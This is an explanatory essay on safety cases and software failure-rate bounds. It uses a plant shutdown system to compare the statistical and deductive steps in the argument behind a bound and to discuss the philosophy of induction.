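# Does a violated failure-rate bound refute a safety case? Probabilistic and deductive arguments compared

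## Safety cases, failure rates and what it means to violate a bound

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one for approval, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires one from makers of infusion pumps. A safety case often includes a failure-rate bound, which is a claim that the true probability of failure, per hour or per demand (an occasion on which the system has to act), is at most some stated value. A single failure in service does not disprove such a bound the way a counterexample disproves a theorem, since a bound of 1 in 1,000 allows for some failures, but it can still be evidence against the bound.

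The definitions of "safety case" in use differ little. British defence engineers use the one in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Bishop and Bloomfield's definition in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (1995) ends with the same phrase. Anyone who signs a safety case therefore claims only that the system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment, and the argument may not cover a different environment.

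In *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a safety case has claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the operator can verify with appropriate confidence, for instance that reactor fuel remains an intact barrier to the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. The evidence consists of facts from engineering calculations, test results and the records of operating plants. The argument is the reasoning connecting the evidence to the claim. The guide replaced two older ones in 2026. According to ONR's announcement, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator wants operators to return to using safety cases to run their plants, and to stop writing them mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

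### Where safety cases came from

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, agrees that the British nuclear industry began writing them after Windscale (a 1965 law made them compulsory). But he gives much of the credit for their spread to the Robens Report of 1972, the work of a government committee that was not set up in response to any recent disaster. The report held that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Support for this approach grew because of the disasters that followed. The Flixborough explosion killed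 28 people, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy followed before Britain had put its new regulations into force. After 167 people died on Piper Alpha, the inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for the offshore industry.

Rushby adds that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of that change. It is hard to know how much of the fall was due to safety cases, because the industry had just lost 167 people and was presumably making many other changes too. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for serious research on whether safety cases improve safety and found very little. They considered the success stories from big projects little more than detailed anecdotes, and concluded only that hardly anyone has tested the method.

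Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and its rationale. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor that relied more heavily on computers, including for its safety-critical shutdown system. The engineers working on the safety case realised they had no good way to fit computers into it. According to Rushby, they responded by demanding an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. The structured safety case therefore began, roughly, with a computerised shutdown system, which is the running example below.

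### Kinds of argument

Bishop and Bloomfield, of the London firm Adelard, added the inference rule to claim, argument and evidence. The inference rule is what justifies the step from the evidence to the claim. They sorted safety arguments largely by the rule each one uses.

In a deterministic argument, the evidence can be axioms, the rule is predicate logic, and the result is a proof. One example is a chemical plant that never holds enough of two substances to make an explosive mass. Another is a proof that a communications protocol cannot deadlock, a state in which every party waits forever for another. A probabilistic argument uses evidence such as component failure rates and assumptions of independence, and applies statistical analysis to calculate the probability of, say, a dangerous failure. In a qualitative argument, the evidence might be that the builders followed a standard or a set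 of design rules, and the rule of inference is an acceptance criterion, which at its crudest is a completed checklist.

Real safety cases mix deterministic and probabilistic arguments. Suppose an engineer proves that a plant is safe provided at least two feed pumps are always available. The proof is deterministic, but pumps break, so the engineer separately calculates the chance that fewer than two will be available and claims only, say, a 0.999 chance of safe operation per year. An accident with only one pump running would not refute the proof, because its condition was not met. Bishop and Bloomfield allow such mixtures as long as the engineer converts each result to the right type before using it at the next level. For example, a proof that a subsystem has no design faults enters a probabilistic argument as a failure rate of zero.

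A bound based on testing rests on a probabilistic argument. The assessor treats the whole system as a black box, runs it many times or collects its past record, and infers the failure rate from the failures observed.

Logicians have an older way of classifying arguments, which doesn't match the engineers' categories. An argument is deductive if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. For example, the library closes on Mondays and today is Monday, so the library is closed today. Rushby distinguishes validity from soundness. Such an argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Validity can be checked by logic alone, but checking whether the premises are true requires evidence about the world.

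An inductive argument has premises that support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, the 8:15 train has run every weekday this year, so it will run tomorrow. News of a strike would undermine this argument, even though its premise would still be true. Rushby considers safety cases as a whole to be inductive, if only because nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size.

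A probabilistic argument uses numbers to reach its conclusion. For example, the 8:15 has been late on 10 of the last 100 mornings, so it is late about one morning in ten, and the chance that it will be on time on all five mornings next week is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent. This argument has an inductive step, which infers the rate from a sample, and a deductive step, which derives the 59 per cent from that rate and the assumption that one morning's delay has no bearing on the next. A failure-rate bound also involves both kinds of step.

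### How software can have a failure probability

A failure probability has a clear meaning for a valve, which wears out unpredictably. Software does not wear out, and unless the hardware fails, a program run twice from the same state with the same inputs will do the same thing both times. It can therefore seem like a category mistake to say that a program fails one time in a thousand.

In the lecture slides *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) grants that a bug that causes a failure is certain to cause it again in similar circumstances. But the circumstances form a stochastic process, meaning that they arise at random, so there is a probability of meeting the ones that trigger the bug. Suppose the shutdown software always mishandles one combination of signals, two sensors reporting in the same millisecond while the pressure is falling. If the plant produces that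 combination at random in 1 demand in 5,000, and the software has no other faults, then the software's probability of failure on demand is 1 in 5,000.

Bishop and Bloomfield make the same point with a model in which reliability depends on the number of faults, their size and location, and the distribution of inputs. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile, meaning the situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs. A fault that no input reaches does not reduce reliability. If the profile changes, the failure rate may change radically even though the code stays the same. A failure rate therefore describes a system under a particular profile, and a figure quoted without the profile is incomplete.

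*Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) states that to measure a failure rate, testers must select test cases with exactly the probabilities that real operation would produce. When they can do that, direct measurement is feasible down to a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand.

Some industries need far lower failure rates. Rushby's slides reconstruct the reasoning behind the best-known target, civil aviation's one failure in a billion hours per system. A thousand aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 100 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten software-based systems that could cause a catastrophe, the target allows roughly one such failure in the life of the fleet. Showing that rate by testing would take about 114,000 years, so the industry relies on reviews, analysis and disciplined development instead. Rushby asks how much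 of that work corresponds to which failure rate, and does not think anyone has properly answered the question.

### The shutdown system, and four ways to violate its bound

The example used from here on has a failure-rate bound well within the range that testing can check. A plant has an emergency shutdown system. A demand occurs whenever conditions require the plant to stop, and the system fails if the plant does not stop in time. The owner claims that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. Testers ran 3,000 demands without a failure, which supports the claim at the 95 per cent confidence level, because a system that exceeded the bound would pass all 3,000 less than 5 per cent of the time. The owner then put the system into service, where it has now received 2,000 demands.

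Suppose for now that the tests had the same mix of situations as real operation, that nobody has changed the system since, and that the result of one demand does not affect the next. The true failure rate *p* is the share of demands that would end in failure if demands of this mix kept arriving indefinitely. Under these assumptions, the system survives *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the expression Rushby uses for software with a fault in it.

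Now someone says that the bound was violated. They might mean any of these:

1. The system failed at least once.
2. The observed frequency of failure is above 1 in 1,000.
3. A statistical test rejects the bound, because a record this bad would be too improbable if the bound were true.
4. The true failure rate is above 1 in 1,000.

If the system failed exactly once in its 2,000 demands and its true rate is 1 in 2,000, which nobody at the plant could know, then both the observed frequency and the true rate are half of what the bound allows. No ordinary test would reject the bound, because a system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in 2,000 demands with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 86 per cent. So a failure can occur while every other statement on the list is false. This is not unlikely, since a system with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has a 63 per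 cent chance of failing at least once in that many demands.

Three failures in 2,000 demands give an observed frequency of 1.5 in 1,000, which is above the bound of 1 in 1,000. A system exactly at the bound would have three or more failures about 32 per cent of the time, so few statisticians would reject the bound on this evidence, although anyone who only compares the two numbers will call it a violation. With six failures, a test at the conventional 5 per cent level rejects the bound, because a system at the bound would have six or more less than 2 per cent of the time. Even then, the true rate might be 1 in 1,000 or lower and the owner very unlucky.

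A false bound can also go undetected. If the true rate is 1 in 800, the bound is false, but the system still has about an 8 per cent chance of getting through all 2,000 demands without a failure, and no one would then have reason to report a violation.

The owner most wants to know the true failure rate, but nobody can observe it, and an observed failure is compatible with a true bound. Regulators expect a response even while this uncertainty remains. Under ONR's guide, the safety case for an operating plant must keep up with equipment failures and operational experience, so a single failure may be reason enough for a nuclear operator to reopen the document. Reopening it does not necessarily mean changing it. The owner might record the event and leave the argument alone, withdraw the figure of 1 in 1,000, or keep the figure and look for new grounds. Which of the four kinds of violation, if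 any, obliges the owner to revise the argument itself?

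## Reading what a failure-rate bound claims

Whether the owner must revise the argument after a violation depends on the argument's full claim. "At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands" is short for that claim, which also includes a confidence level and several assumptions about the tests. These are easiest to find by tracing how the testers got from 3,000 demands without a failure to the figure of 1 in 1,000.

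### From a sample to a bound

The probability of a clean run of *n* demands, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, falls as the true failure rate *p* rises. The testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 3,000 demands, *p* is 0.000998, which the testers round to 1 in 1,000 and report as the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is about 3/*n* for large *n*. So 300 demands without a failure give a bound of 1 in 100, and 30,000 give 1 in 10,000. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

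Both numbers appear in a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table to criticise the approach. The table lists how many failure-free demands existing software needs for each safety integrity level, which is a band of failure rates. The third level covers rates from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 and requires 30,000 failure-free demands at 95 per cent confidence, which corresponds to the strict end of the band, 1 in 10,000. The shutdown system's 3,000 would qualify it only for the second level.

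Testers can also calculate a bound when the system has failed during the tests. The number of failures follows the binomial distribution, which *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses to model software failures. The probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* demands is C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* demands fail. If testers saw *k* failures, the bound is the failure rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5 per cent of the time.

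| Failures seen | 95 per cent bound | Bound after 3,000 demands | Demands needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 1 in 630 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 1 in 480 | about 6,300 |

One failure in 3,000 demands is only a third of the rate the owner allows, so nothing in the record suggests that the system is worse than 1 in 1,000. However, the tests now support the 1 in 1,000 bound at only about 80 per cent confidence, down from 95 per cent.

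Daniels and Tudor write that the mathematical models require a record with no failures, and that testers must start again after a failure. That is right if someone has repaired the software, because it is then a different system. If the software is unchanged, the second and third rows of the table apply and the testers can continue.

### What 95 per cent confidence means

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If many testers used the method on many systems, and their assumptions held, at least 95 per cent of their bounds would be true. Up to 1 in 20 could be false even though nobody had made a mistake.

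The chance that a system with a clean record meets the bound depends partly on how good the systems were to begin with, so it need not be 95 per cent. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 different shutdown systems, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 900, slightly too high, and tests each one on 3,000 demands. About 36 of them will pass without a failure, and the manufacturer will claim a bound of 1 in 1,000 for each of those, which is false in all 36 cases. The method has still worked as it should, since the other 964 or so systems get bounds of 1 in 630 or weaker, which are true. Someone who sees only the clean results therefore cannot tell from the confidence level how many of the claims are true.

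Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, find this meaning of confidence "rather contrived" because it refers to a set of hypothetical experiments. They prefer Bayesian methods, which do give a probability that the rate is below the bound but require assessors to state how probable they considered each rate before the tests.

The 5 per cent limits only the risk of accepting a bad system. Butler and Finelli also count the risk of rejecting a good one, which is large here. A shutdown system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 demands, half the maximum the owner allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. So a failed acceptance test is weak evidence that a system misses its target.

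The same evidence can also support different failure-rate bounds at different confidence levels. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, discuss a rule used by reactor analysts that 59 runs of a computer model are supposed to cover 95 per cent of the possible outcomes with 95 per cent confidence. They point out that the same runs cover 98 per cent of the outcomes with about 70 per cent confidence, and that analysts don't mention that other pairs are just as valid. Similarly, the owner of the shutdown system could use the 3,000 clean demands to claim a failure rate below 1 in 650 at 99 per cent confidence, or below 1 in 4,300 at 50 per cent. Reporting only the second rate, without its confidence level, would make the system look much better on the same evidence.

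### What the testers assume

The formula (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> multiplies together the chances of success on each demand, which is correct only if the demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when they are not. In their most extreme case, a system that passes the first test passes all of them. A system that fails to meet a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can then have a 99.99 per cent chance of passing any number of tests, and tests after the first add no evidence. Salako and Zhao consider independence reasonable when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them, which is plausible for a shutdown system.

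Daniels and Tudor think the assumption is usually unwarranted, because most programs store information from one run to the next. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on run 65,536 and causes a wrong output. After 65,535 successful runs the testers would be very confident, but the next run would be certain to fail. Another of their imaginary programs cannot handle 29 February. If it were started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020.

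These examples refute slightly less than they seem to. By the rule of three, 35,040 clean hours support a bound of at most 1 failure in about 11,700 hours. A program that fails once every leap day averages 1 failure in about 35,000 hours over the long run, so the bound is true. It is also true for the counter if the program recovers after each overflow. The testers' mistake was to assume that every hour carries the same risk. An owner who runs a thousand copies and expects their failures to be spread over the years will instead have all thousand fail on the same leap day.

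The system must also stay the same. Daniels and Tudor restrict any claim to the tested version on the tested hardware, unless someone can justify why a change leaves the old data valid. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, warns that every software update to a self-driving car may invalidate its earlier mileage. Chambers (2025), in the same thread, holds that changing one line of code, or one parameter in a neural network, always invalidates it. That seems too strict as logic, since correcting a typo in a help screen will not usually affect the brakes. But showing that a change is harmless requires an argument about the design, which earlier test miles cannot provide, however many there are.

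The tests must also follow the operational profile. Suppose that in 1 per cent of real demands a sensor drops out just as the pressure rises, and that the system fails on a fifth of those. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 500, twice the bound. If the testers thought this situation was ten times rarer than it is, and included it in only 1 test in 1,000, the system has a 55 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Such errors are hard to correct for afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers did not know how to characterise the "stress" of a software system's environment in a way that would relate one environment to another.

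A failure-rate bound also depends on detecting the failures. The test oracle, which is whatever decides if a test result is correct, can be wrong. If it catches only half the failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support a bound of 1 in 500, because the tests bound only the rate of failures that the oracle catches, and the total rate is twice that.

The last assumption is that the testers fixed their plan in advance and reported everything. Butler and Finelli have testers decide before they begin how many systems to put on test and how many failures to stop at. If testers may instead start over after a failure without changing anything, and report only the clean run, a system exactly at the bound has about a 14 per cent chance of passing within three attempts, rather than 5 per cent.

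### Questions to ask about a bound

National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes explicit claims the first of its requirements, on the ground that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For a failure-rate bound, that means a reader should be able to find the answers to these questions in the safety case:

- Failures per what? Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per demand for a shutdown system and a rate per hour for equipment that is always in control. For flight controls a rate per flight may be better, because the risk is highest at take-off and landing. The unit is easy to lose in quotation. Butler and Finelli's main example is a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour.
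- At what confidence, and with how many failures in the tests?
- For which version of the software, on which hardware?
- In which environment, and how do the testers know that their mix of demands matches it? An overall rate can also hide situations with a much higher one. Koopman calls these risk hot-spots.
- What counts as a failure? Koopman complains that makers of self-driving cars can pick the definition that suits them, for instance only crashes that led to a paid insurance claim. Another choice is whether software fails when it departs from its specification or when it does something dangerous. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software, exactly as specified, held back the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing-gear struts registered weight. Under the first definition that was not a software failure.

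For the shutdown system, a late stop is a failure whatever the reason. If a stuck valve delays the stop, the failure counts against the bound even though the software worked correctly.

### Why testing alone cannot support very low rates

By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. The 114,000 years in Rushby's slides is one billion hours, which would support the target with only 63 per cent confidence.

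Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, did the calculation for their ten-hour mission. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. To see whether debugging could shorten the wait, Butler and Finelli extrapolated a reliability growth model for six experimental programs. Such models predict how the failure rate falls as programmers find and remove bugs. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. It takes this long because the large bugs show up first and the ones that remain rarely cause failures.

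Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate watches a system run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is 50:50. So for even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. They grant that one can quibble about how they represent ignorance, but quibbling doesn't remove a gap of several orders of magnitude.

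Systems that rarely have to act and that testers can exercise quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli assume that a test takes a tenth of a second. Reaching their target then takes 1.14 million years of testing if the system receives ten inputs a second in real use, but only 16 days if it receives one a month. Similarly, a plant that needs the shutdown system once a year would take 3,000 years to produce 3,000 demands, but testers who can simulate one every ten minutes finish in three weeks. Butler and Finelli are not very hopeful about this exception, since slow systems tend to need longer for each input and someone still has to check every answer.

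Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their best-known figure, 8.8 billion miles, is the test driving needed to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent. An estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths, and human drivers cause roughly one per 92 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 400 years to cover the distance. A zero-failure bound at the human rate would take much less driving, about 275 million miles, or twelve and a half years for the same fleet.

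Jones (2025) criticised the figure in December 2025, in the mailing-list thread to which Koopman and Chambers contributed. Jones accepted the arithmetic but found the 400 years "just silly", and asked why the calculation assumed only 100 cars, since a fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Jones also suspected that Kalra and Paddock had settled on their conclusion before picking the numbers.

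Strigini (2025), who co-wrote the 1993 paper, replied that the conclusion is right if mileage without accidents is the only evidence. He conceded that the calculation's assumptions, such as an unchanging car and unchanging roads, are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even when every mile counts as evidence was too optimistic. On fleet size, he pointed out that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before allowing it, not whether cars already on the road have proved safe.

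Strigini seems to be right on that point. Jones's 100,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in less than six months, so evidence accumulates quickly once a large fleet is driving. But if the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would die while the evidence accumulated. Ladkin (2025), who had started the thread, was more bothered that Kalra and Paddock cited neither of the 1993 papers.

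### What fills the gap

When testing cannot reach the target, engineers either support it with other kinds of evidence or arrange things so that they don't need it.

Aviation takes the first course. According to Rushby's slides, the software standard DO-178B sets 57 verification and validation objectives for software at the 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour level, 65 at 10<sup>−7</sup> and 66 at 10<sup>−9</sup>. The last two levels therefore differ by only one objective, although their failure rates differ by a factor of 100. The committee behind the current version, DO-178C, warns against inferring a failure rate from these levels. Littlewood and Strigini argued that, under the earlier version, regulators required a very low failure probability, could not confirm it, and so certified the software by an insufficient method.

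Daniels and Tudor answer that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. (Tudor's company sells verification tools, and the paper recommends that kind of tool.) The record is impressive, but it depends on the definition of failure. Daniels and Tudor attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to software that correctly implemented bad requirements, so those crashes don't count. A good record for past aircraft also doesn't show how a regulator can tell at certification that a new type won't be one of the rare bad ones, which is the question Strigini raised in the thread.

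Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who has no prior opinion of a development method and then learns that all *n* systems it produced were successful. For this assessor, the probability that the next system will also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

The British nuclear industry has preferred to require less reliability from its software. Guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite did not allow an assumed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. An owner who needs a lower figure adds a second, separate protection system. Salako and Zhao give the targets for the Sizewell B power station as 1 in 1,000 for the software-based primary system and 1 in 10,000 for a hardwired secondary one. Testing can demonstrate both figures. The combined failure probability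 is 1 in 10 million only if the two systems fail independently, and testing that figure directly would take 30 million demands without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. A hardwired backup presumably shares fewer weaknesses with software than a second program would, but that claim also needs a supporting argument.

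A good deal therefore depends on judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect experts' opinions to keep an important role in such cases, because much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of the system. For a target like one failure in a billion hours, nearly all the confidence must exist before the tests begin. The owner of the shutdown system, by contrast, got the figure of 1 in 1,000 from the tests, and has little other support for it if one of the assumptions behind them turns out to be false.

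## Separating the deductive steps of the argument from the inductive ones

The owner argues from 3,000 clean tests to a claim about the plant, and only some steps of the argument are deductive. An inductive step can have a false conclusion even when all its premises are true, so after a failure the owner may search the premises for a mistake and find none.

### How new information can remove support

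New information cannot weaken the inference in a deductive argument. In the library example, it still follows that the library is closed today if someone adds that the librarian's car is outside. Someone who finds the library open has learned that a premise is false, perhaps because the opening hours have changed, but the inference is still valid.

Adding premises to an inductive argument, however, can undermine its conclusion, so logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. Rushby borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Suppose a neighbour mentions that Peterson goes to Mass every Sunday. Both premises are still true, but the conclusion is no longer reasonable. If the neighbour adds that Peterson is the church's paid organist, the conclusion becomes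 fairly reasonable again.

A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that it follows from the evidence. Ten failures in 3,000 demands at a sister plant with the same software would be a rebutting defeater for the owner's bound. Discovering that the testers' failure alarm had been disconnected for half the tests would be an undercutting defeater. It would make the clean record much weaker evidence for the bound, but would give no reason to think the system fails often. In both cases, it would still be true that the testers recorded no failures.

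An undercut conclusion may still be true. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) retells Bertrand Russell's story of someone who gets the right time, two o'clock, from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Rushby does not find Pollock's classification very helpful for reviewing safety cases. It seems more useful after an incident, because the bound's owner needs better evidence if the bound is undercut but may need a better system if it is rebutted.

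### The shutdown argument, line by line

Written out in full, the owner's argument has seven lines.

| Line | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The testers ran 3,000 demands and recorded no failures. | Observation |
| 2 | The system did not fail on any of them. | Inductive, from line 1 |
| 3 | Each test demand had the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. | Inductive, from knowledge of the system and the tests |
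| 4 | If *p* were above 1 in 1,000, a clean run would have had a probability below 5 per cent. | Deductive, from line 3 |
| 5 | *p* is at most 1 in 1,000. | Inductive, from lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Demands in the plant fail at the same rate as the test demands. | Inductive, from knowledge of the plant and the tests |
| 7 | The true failure rate in the plant is at most 1 in 1,000. | Deductive, from lines 5 and 6 |

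Line 4 is a direct inference, which goes from a known rate to the chance of a sample. It only requires multiplication, and anyone who accepts line 3 has to accept it, so it is deductive even though it mentions a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the dominant view is that probability logic, which studies how probabilities carry over from premises to conclusions, belongs entirely to deductive logic.

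Line 5 is an inverse inference, from a sample to the rate. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 800 has a 2.3 per cent chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. If the owner has such a system, the first four lines are true and line 5 is false. More failure-free tests would make this less likely, but no number of them could rule it out.

It follows deductively that either *p* is at most 1 in 1,000 or an event with less than a 5 per cent chance occurred. This is close to line 5, but the owner would like to drop the second possibility, and no rule of deduction allows that. Adding "with 95 per cent confidence" does not make the step deductive, because the phrase describes the method and not this particular bound.

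Line 7 is also deductive. It follows from lines 5 and 6, so if the bound is false for the plant, at least one of them is false. Line 6 is about demands after testing ended, and no test result can entail anything about those.

### Hume's problem and exchangeability

In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. *The Problem of Induction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) presents his problem as a dilemma. Nobody can prove the resemblance deductively, because only necessary truths have deductive proofs, and it is not a necessary truth that the future will be like the past. Arguing inductively that the resemblance has usually held so far is circular, because that argument already relies on it. An owner who defended line 6 by saying that bounds from earlier test campaigns had held up well would be making this inductive argument.

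Engineers can run a plant without solving Hume's problem of induction, but it helps to know what they are assuming. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's answer, in the 1930s, was exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the outcomes carries no information. An assessor who makes this judgement gives the same probability to any two sequences of the same length with the same number of failures. If there is one failure in three demands, for example, it is equally likely to come first, second or third.

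De Finetti proved that if a sequence of demands could go on indefinitely and the assessor considers it exchangeable, then the assessor's probability for any particular sequence of *n* demands with *k* failures must have this form:

P = ∫ *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> d*F*(*p*)

The expression being averaged is the probability of that sequence if demands are independent and fail at rate *p*. *F* is a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*. So the assessor has to reason as if the system had a fixed but unknown failure rate, with *F* as their opinion about it before the tests. Judging the tests and the plant's later demands to be a single exchangeable sequence replaces both line 3 and line 6.

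Exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee that the assessor will learn anything from the tests. An assessor who is certain from the start that *p* is 1 in 100 can consider the demands exchangeable and still expect 1 failure in 100 after 3,000 demands without a failure. After the same tests, and with equally correct mathematics, an assessor who began with *p* equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 will put the chance of failure on the next demand at 1 in 3,002.

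De Finetti's theorem doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction either, since exchangeability is a judgement about demands that nobody has seen, but it makes that judgement specific enough to argue about. In the imaginary program whose counter overflows on run 65,536, whether a run fails depends only on its place in the sequence, so an assessor who knew about the counter would not call the runs exchangeable. An owner who updates the software between testing and operation also has to explain why it makes no difference whether a failure comes just before the update or just after it.

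### Does probability describe induction at all?

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives, think that probability theory does capture inductive reasoning. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, explores a version in which the overall support for a hypothesis is its probability in light of all the evidence. A new piece of evidence confirms the hypothesis if it makes that probability higher than it would otherwise have been. The natural measure of the support that evidence *e* gives to hypothesis *h* is then the size of the increase:

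*s*(*h*, *e*) = P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)

Popper and Miller (1983) argued in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* that this quantity is not inductive support. Popper held that science progresses by refuting hypotheses rather than by making them probable.

Let *h* be the statement that the owner's bound is true, and *e* the statement that the test run was clean. Popper and Miller split *h* into two statements that are together equivalent to it:

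- *h* or *e*: the bound is true, or the run was clean.
- *h* or not *e*: the bound is true, or the run was not clean.

The support that *e* gives to *h* is the sum of the support it gives to "*h* or *e*" and to "*h* or not *e*". A clean run, *e*, entails "*h* or *e*", so it raises that statement's probability to 1. It can never raise the probability of "*h* or not *e*", which changes by −(1 − P(*h* given *e*))(1 − P(*e*)). This second statement means "if the run was clean, the bound is true". A failure during the tests would have made it true automatically, and a clean run removes that possibility.

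Popper and Miller described "*h* or not *e*" as everything in the hypothesis *h* that goes beyond the evidence *e*. If so, the evidence supports only what it already entails and counts against the rest. They concluded that all probabilistic support is purely deductive.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1984) denied that "*h* or not *e*" is the part that goes beyond the evidence. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepts the split but argues against the conclusion with two numerical examples. The table applies his numbers to the shutdown system.

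| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Bound true, run clean | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bound true, run not clean | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bound false, run clean | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bound false, run not clean | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Effect of a clean run on "*h* or *e*" | 0.7 to 1 (+0.3) | 0.9 to 1 (+0.1) |
| Effect on "*h* or not *e*" | 0.8 to 0.6 (−0.2) | 0.8 to 0.6 (−0.2) |
| Effect on *h* | 0.5 to 0.6 (+0.1) | 0.7 to 0.6 (−0.1) |

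The loss is 0.2 in both examples, yet a clean run supports the bound in example A and counts against it in example B. Example B would be a strange test, since bad systems pass it more often than good ones. The difference between the examples must come from "*h* or *e*", and it cannot be deductive, because the logical relations between the statements are the same in both. Eells adds that purely deductive support has no degrees, since evidence either entails a statement or it doesn't. The gains of 0.3 and 0.1 depend on how probable "*h* or *e*" was before the test, which is not a matter of logic. In his view, Popper and Miller confused purely deductive support with support for something that the evidence entails.

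Eells's reply seems convincing, but it doesn't let Bayesians avoid Hume's problem of induction. Once an assessor has filled in the first four rows of the table, the new probability of 0.6 follows by arithmetic. The assessor makes the inductive judgement when filling in those rows, and another assessor could fill them in differently. The dispute also makes little practical difference to the owner, because both sides agree that a clean run in example A raises the probability of the bound from 0.5 to 0.6, and disagree only about whether to call that induction.

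### How doubt adds up in a valid argument

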